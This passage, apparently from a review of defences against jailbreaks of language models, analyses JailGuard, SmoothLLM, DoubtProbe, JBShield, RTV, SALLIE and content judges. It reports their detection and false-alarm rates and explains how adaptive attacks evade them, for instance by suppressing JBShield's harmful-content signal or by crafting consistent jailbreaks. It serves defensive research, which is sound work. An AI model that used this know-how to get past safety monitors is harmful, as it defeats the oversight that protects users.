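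JailGuard caught every attack with 32 variants, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Some attacks in the full dataset were mild requests that the model answered willingly, and a random sample this large probably included a few. If so, JailGuard probably flagged them because of ordinary differences in wording, as it did with the benign question about Antarctica.

The next table gives the chance that all N answers agree if each variant independently produces the usual answer with the probability in the first column.

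| Chance of the usual answer | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 52% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

These figures apply equally to harmful and benign prompts. Using 32 variants instead of 8 would stop nearly all jailbreaks that work on 90% of their variants. But it would also flag almost half of benign prompts at a stability of about 98%, the average implied by JailGuard's results. Attackers can respond by keeping only their most stable jailbreaks, while ordinary users have no reason to test their questions for stability.

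Lowering the threshold can also flag benign requests. In the worked example with four matching harmful answers, the largest divergence was 0.0007. The benign request for a fake chatbot conversation produced divergences of 0.002 to 0.013. Any threshold low enough to flag the harmful answers would therefore flag that request too. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 1 and found that their text mutators were usually most accurate with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05.

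A better way of comparing answers might reduce false alarms caused by differences in wording. Zhang and colleagues tried two larger models for turning answers into vectors, but average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Even a perfect measure of meaning wouldn't expose a consistent attack, because it would rate matching harmful answers as more alike.

### Stronger or secret perturbations

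Heavier damage to the prompt can break some jailbreaks that survive light edits, but it can also make a defence flag more benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard with its usual perturbations and with SmoothLLM's character swaps. With the swaps, JailGuard caught 84.48% of attacks, slightly fewer than the usual 86.10%. The share of benign prompts it flagged, calculated from the published results, rose from 14% to 36%.

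A perturbation can also remove the harmful meaning, which would stop even a very consistent attack, but it would also remove meaning from benign prompts. SemanticSmooth limits this damage by learning which prompts to rewrite heavily, so it already depends partly on recognising suspicious content.

Defenders could also keep the perturbations secret. This conflicts with a rule of security, usually credited to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. Only the key should need to be secret, because a leaked key is easy to replace. In SmoothLLM and JailGuard, the random choices serve as the key. They are new for every prompt, but an attacker doesn't have to guess them if the jailbreak works under nearly all of them.

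A secret perturbation could still stop an attack prepared only against known perturbations. But attackers can learn from a system's responses without being told how it works. Nasr and colleagues' automated search did this and beat MELON 76% of the time.

In one small test, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew how JailGuard's targeted mutators choose the important sentences and tried to mislead them. On 200 attack prompts, the detection rate fell from 90% to 84% for targeted replacement and from 84% to 82.5% for targeted insertion. JailGuard therefore doesn't rely heavily on keeping secret how the mutators choose sentences. But the researchers modified existing attack prompts and didn't search for ones that produce consistent answers, so the test doesn't measure how well JailGuard would detect a consistent attack.

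### What agreement cannot reveal

If a model has no tendency to refuse a harmful request, its answers to variants of that request will probably agree as closely as its answers to variants of a harmless one. The defence then can't use agreement to identify the harmful request.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. If A is the pattern of agreement among the answers, then

odds of an attack after seeing A = odds before × P(A if attack) / P(A if benign).

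On Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack set, JailGuard passed about 14% of attacks and 86% of benign prompts, so an attack was about 0.16 times as likely to pass as a benign prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the chance that a prompt that passes is an attack is about one in 6,200. But if attackers submit only prompts whose answers agree as often as those to benign prompts, attacks are as likely to pass as benign prompts, and the chance stays at one in 1,000.

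Adding variants or changing the threshold can't help in that case. Any rule that uses only agreement between answers will flag the harmful and benign prompts at the same rate, so catching 90% of the attacks would mean blocking 90% of the benign prompts.

This argument fully applies only when the two patterns of agreement are the same. In practice, a model may add warnings to some harmful answers or occasionally refuse, which leaves a weak signal that a defence could detect by using more variants.

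A jailbreak may also be stable because a role-play scenario overrides the model's refusal in every paraphrase of the request, even though the model's internal state still differs from its state for an ordinary question. Comparing the answers would not reveal the attack, but a defence that reads the internal state might. If the internal state also matches that for an ordinary question, the defence has to judge the content of the request or the answer.

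### DoubtProbe: a consistency check with a content check

DoubtProbe (Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency by comparing a prompt with a reconstruction of it, instead of comparing answers to variants of the prompt. It also adds a content check. A language model carries out each of its four steps.

1. **Extract.** The model breaks the prompt into a structured list of its instructions, data, code and constraints.
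2. **Reconstruct.** Using only this list, the model writes the request again.
3. **Compare.** The model checks whether important information has disappeared or changed.
4. **Audit.** Separately, the model judges whether the original request is harmful.

DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either the comparison or the audit finds a problem. The first three steps are designed to catch jailbreaks that split a harmful task into pieces, for example in code. If the list leaves out how the pieces fit together, the reconstruction can't recover it, and the mismatch reveals the attack.

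A fluent jailbreak can survive this process intact. The audit is meant for such cases, and Yin and colleagues tested how much it matters by removing each part of the defence separately. In the table, DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a well-known family of role-play templates, and CodeAttack is mostly requests disguised in code or ciphers. The target model was Qwen2.5-72B.

| Defence | DAN succeeds | PAIR succeeds | CodeAttack succeeds | Benign prompts refused |
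|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Reconstruction check only | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Content audit only | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The reconstruction check nearly eliminated CodeAttack's successes but made almost no difference to DAN's. The audit worked much better against PAIR's reworded requests. Even with both checks, about a quarter of the DAN prompts still succeeded, so judging content doesn't reliably catch a coherent role-play either.

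Against DAN, the full system did better than the separate results would suggest. According to an appendix, the auditor also receives the reconstruction, which may state the request more plainly. This could explain the better result, and it makes the two checks less independent than the paper's main description implies.

Yin and colleagues also ran three existing attacks directly against DoubtProbe, using 100 harmful requests. LLM-Fuzzer, which automatically varies jailbreak templates, succeeded on 4% of the requests, PAIR on 10%, and a version of AutoDAN on 22%. These attacks could revise their prompts in response to the defended system, but they were general-purpose, so a search designed to get past both checks might do better.

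How often DoubtProbe refuses harmless requests depends on the model that runs its checks. With Llama 3.1 70B, it refused 6.8% of everyday requests and 2.3% of harmless ones that looked suspicious, compared with 2.2% and 1.6% with Qwen2.5-72B.

DoubtProbe added only about 5% to the response time in a small test, because it ran its checks while the target model was writing its answer. It held the answer back until the checks finished. It still needs four extra model calls for every prompt.

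Yin and colleagues' comparison with SmoothLLM is hard to trust. They report that SmoothLLM refused 96% of benign prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' results imply that its swap version refused about 6%. The teams used different models and counted refusals differently, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### JBShield: reading two signals inside the model

Some defences look for signs of a jailbreak in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. These defences don't need variants of the prompt or the model's answers.

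JBShield, published in 2025, measures two signals, one for harmful content and one for resemblance to a known type of jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that an adapted version of GCG never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested the same defence with a stronger attack. The attack pushed the signal for harmful content below its threshold in nearly every case, while the jailbreak signal stayed above its own. JBShield needs both signals to detect a jailbreak, so suppressing one was enough to evade it.

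The attack succeeded 53.4% of the time in the strongest of the main tests, and 64.1% when the researchers recalibrated JBShield with a different number of examples. These percentages appear to count only the requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt. If so, the attack succeeded on about 47 and 59 of the 100 requests, respectively. JBShield also has a second stage that adjusts the model's activations to encourage a refusal. Including this stage lowered the 53.4% success rate to 30.7%.

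### RTV: looking for prompts that fit neither group

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations align with this direction at each of the last five tokens in three layers. These 15 numbers form the prompt's fingerprint.

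To calibrate RTV, the researchers collected the fingerprints of 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts. For a new prompt with fingerprint f, the distance to either group is

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where μ is the group's average fingerprint and Σ describes how the 15 numbers usually vary together. This measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, treats a deviation as large if it is unusual for that group. RTV takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt if even that is too large.

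RTV therefore flags prompts that resemble neither group, which was true of the successful attacks on JBShield. It doesn't flag a plainly harmful request, because the target model should refuse it anyway.

With its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them. RTV also caught every prompt from five of nine older types of attack. But it caught only 72% of AutoDAN's prompts and 58% of PAIR's, even though none of the nine had been adapted to evade it.

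Derya and Sunar then gave the attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its calibration data and threshold. The better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 7% of requests. It needed an average of 514.5 search steps, about 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

They attribute this result to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. To get a harmful answer, the attacker has to suppress the model's refusal, which they say pushes the activations away from the refusal direction. To get past RTV, the attacker has to make the fingerprint look harmless, which they say requires the opposite.

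Their own measurements don't fit this explanation well. Harmless prompts aligned positively with the refusal direction and harmful ones negatively. In the layer that the attack on JBShield targeted, the attack's prompts ended up near zero, so suppressing refusal seems to have moved harmful requests towards the harmless group. Every prompt that got past RTV had also suppressed refusal, which is what we would expect if the two aims went together.

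The adaptive test may also contain a mistake. The text describes an attack that tries to make the fingerprint look harmless, but the printed formula appears to reward the opposite. In a pilot, the attack worked best when this part of the formula had the lowest weight the researchers tried, which is what we would expect if that part were hindering the attack. The formula may just be a misprint, and checking the code would show whether it is. Until someone does that, the 7% is weak evidence that RTV resists an informed attacker.

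The successful attacks took 181 steps on average, far fewer than the overall average. Derya and Sunar think these attacks involved requests whose activations were already close to those of harmless prompts. If a harmful request produces activations like those of a harmless one, the attack has little refusal to suppress and the fingerprint shows nothing unusual. The researchers suggest that defences against fluent attacks like PAIR may need to combine internal signals with an analysis of the prompt's content.

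All of the RTV results come from Llama 3 8B. The researchers also left out attacks that directly manipulate the model's internal representation of the prompt, and such attacks have beaten similar detectors.

### SALLIE: comparing a prompt with known examples

SALLIE, the detector that Azov and colleagues propose, also reads activations and doesn't need to generate variants or answers. It runs the prompt through the model once and stops before the model starts writing.

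At each of several layers, SALLIE finds the k examples most similar to the incoming prompt in a collection of roughly 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious prompts. In the best configurations, k was between 3 and 11. The layer's score is the share of those k examples that are malicious. SALLIE averages the scores across layers and flags the incoming prompt if the average reaches a threshold.

The labels on the stored examples don't depend on how the model answers. The defence could therefore still detect a consistent attack if the attack's activations resemble those of known attacks, but it would miss a new attack whose activations resemble those of benign prompts.

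Azov and colleagues compared SALLIE with their own run of JailGuard and with two commercial language models that they asked to classify each prompt. The table gives the results for text.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 20% | 6% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 30% | 0.2% |
| JailGuard | 12% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 4% | 0% |
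| GPT-4.1 Mini as judge | 7% | 0% |

SALLIE missed more jailbreaks than JailGuard but was much faster. Its main computation took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for a 1,000-token prompt, while JailGuard took a median of about 12.9 seconds on a different setup.

The researchers set SALLIE's thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of benign validation prompts, but on Gemma 3 it flagged 6% of benign prompts in the final test. The tests also used fixed attack sets, so they don't show how well SALLIE would work against an attacker who searches for prompts with benign neighbours.

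### Could a content judge do the job alone?

In that comparison, the two general-purpose models beat every specialised detector on text jailbreaks and raised no false alarms on 600 benign prompts. But the test may have been easy. It used 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, whose standard set is 313 plainly worded harmful questions. If these were the same questions, the models didn't have to recognise disguised requests.

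Earlier judges flagged benign prompts much more often. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a judge based on GPT-3.5 caught 87.78% of attacks but also flagged about 38% of benign prompts. One was a request for a list of wines to go with steak, apparently flagged because the user had asked for "bullets".

A content judge can use the content of the answers even when they all agree, but that doesn't make it secure. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attacks usually got past the separate filter models they tested. Some requests are also ambiguous. A novelist and a smuggler could send the same prompt asking about smuggling for a story, and no judge could distinguish them from the prompt alone.

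JailGuard could add a judge with little extra computation. If the answers to the variants disagree, it would flag the prompt as it does now. If they agree, it would send one answer to the judge before letting the prompt through. An attack would then have to produce consistent answers that the judge also classifies as harmless. The judge could introduce false positives, and an innocent-looking request might meet both conditions, so this combination would need its own adaptive test.

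### From prototypes to products

The published results for these defences come from research prototypes. Zhang and colleagues designed JailGuard for developers to add to their own systems, but they simulated that setup by repeatedly calling a commercial model. They recommend that developers adjust JailGuard's settings to their own model before using it. Yin and colleagues tested DoubtProbe on their own server. These experiments can't show whether any company uses a perturbation-based defence in a product, and companies may not disclose every safeguard.

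A company's choice of defence also depends on its access to the model. RTV and SALLIE need the model's activations, which a company can read if it runs the model itself. A company that pays another firm for access usually can't read them, but it could still use perturbations or a content judge. Azov and colleagues suggest that it could also run SALLIE on a separate open model that screens each prompt first, but they haven't tested this.
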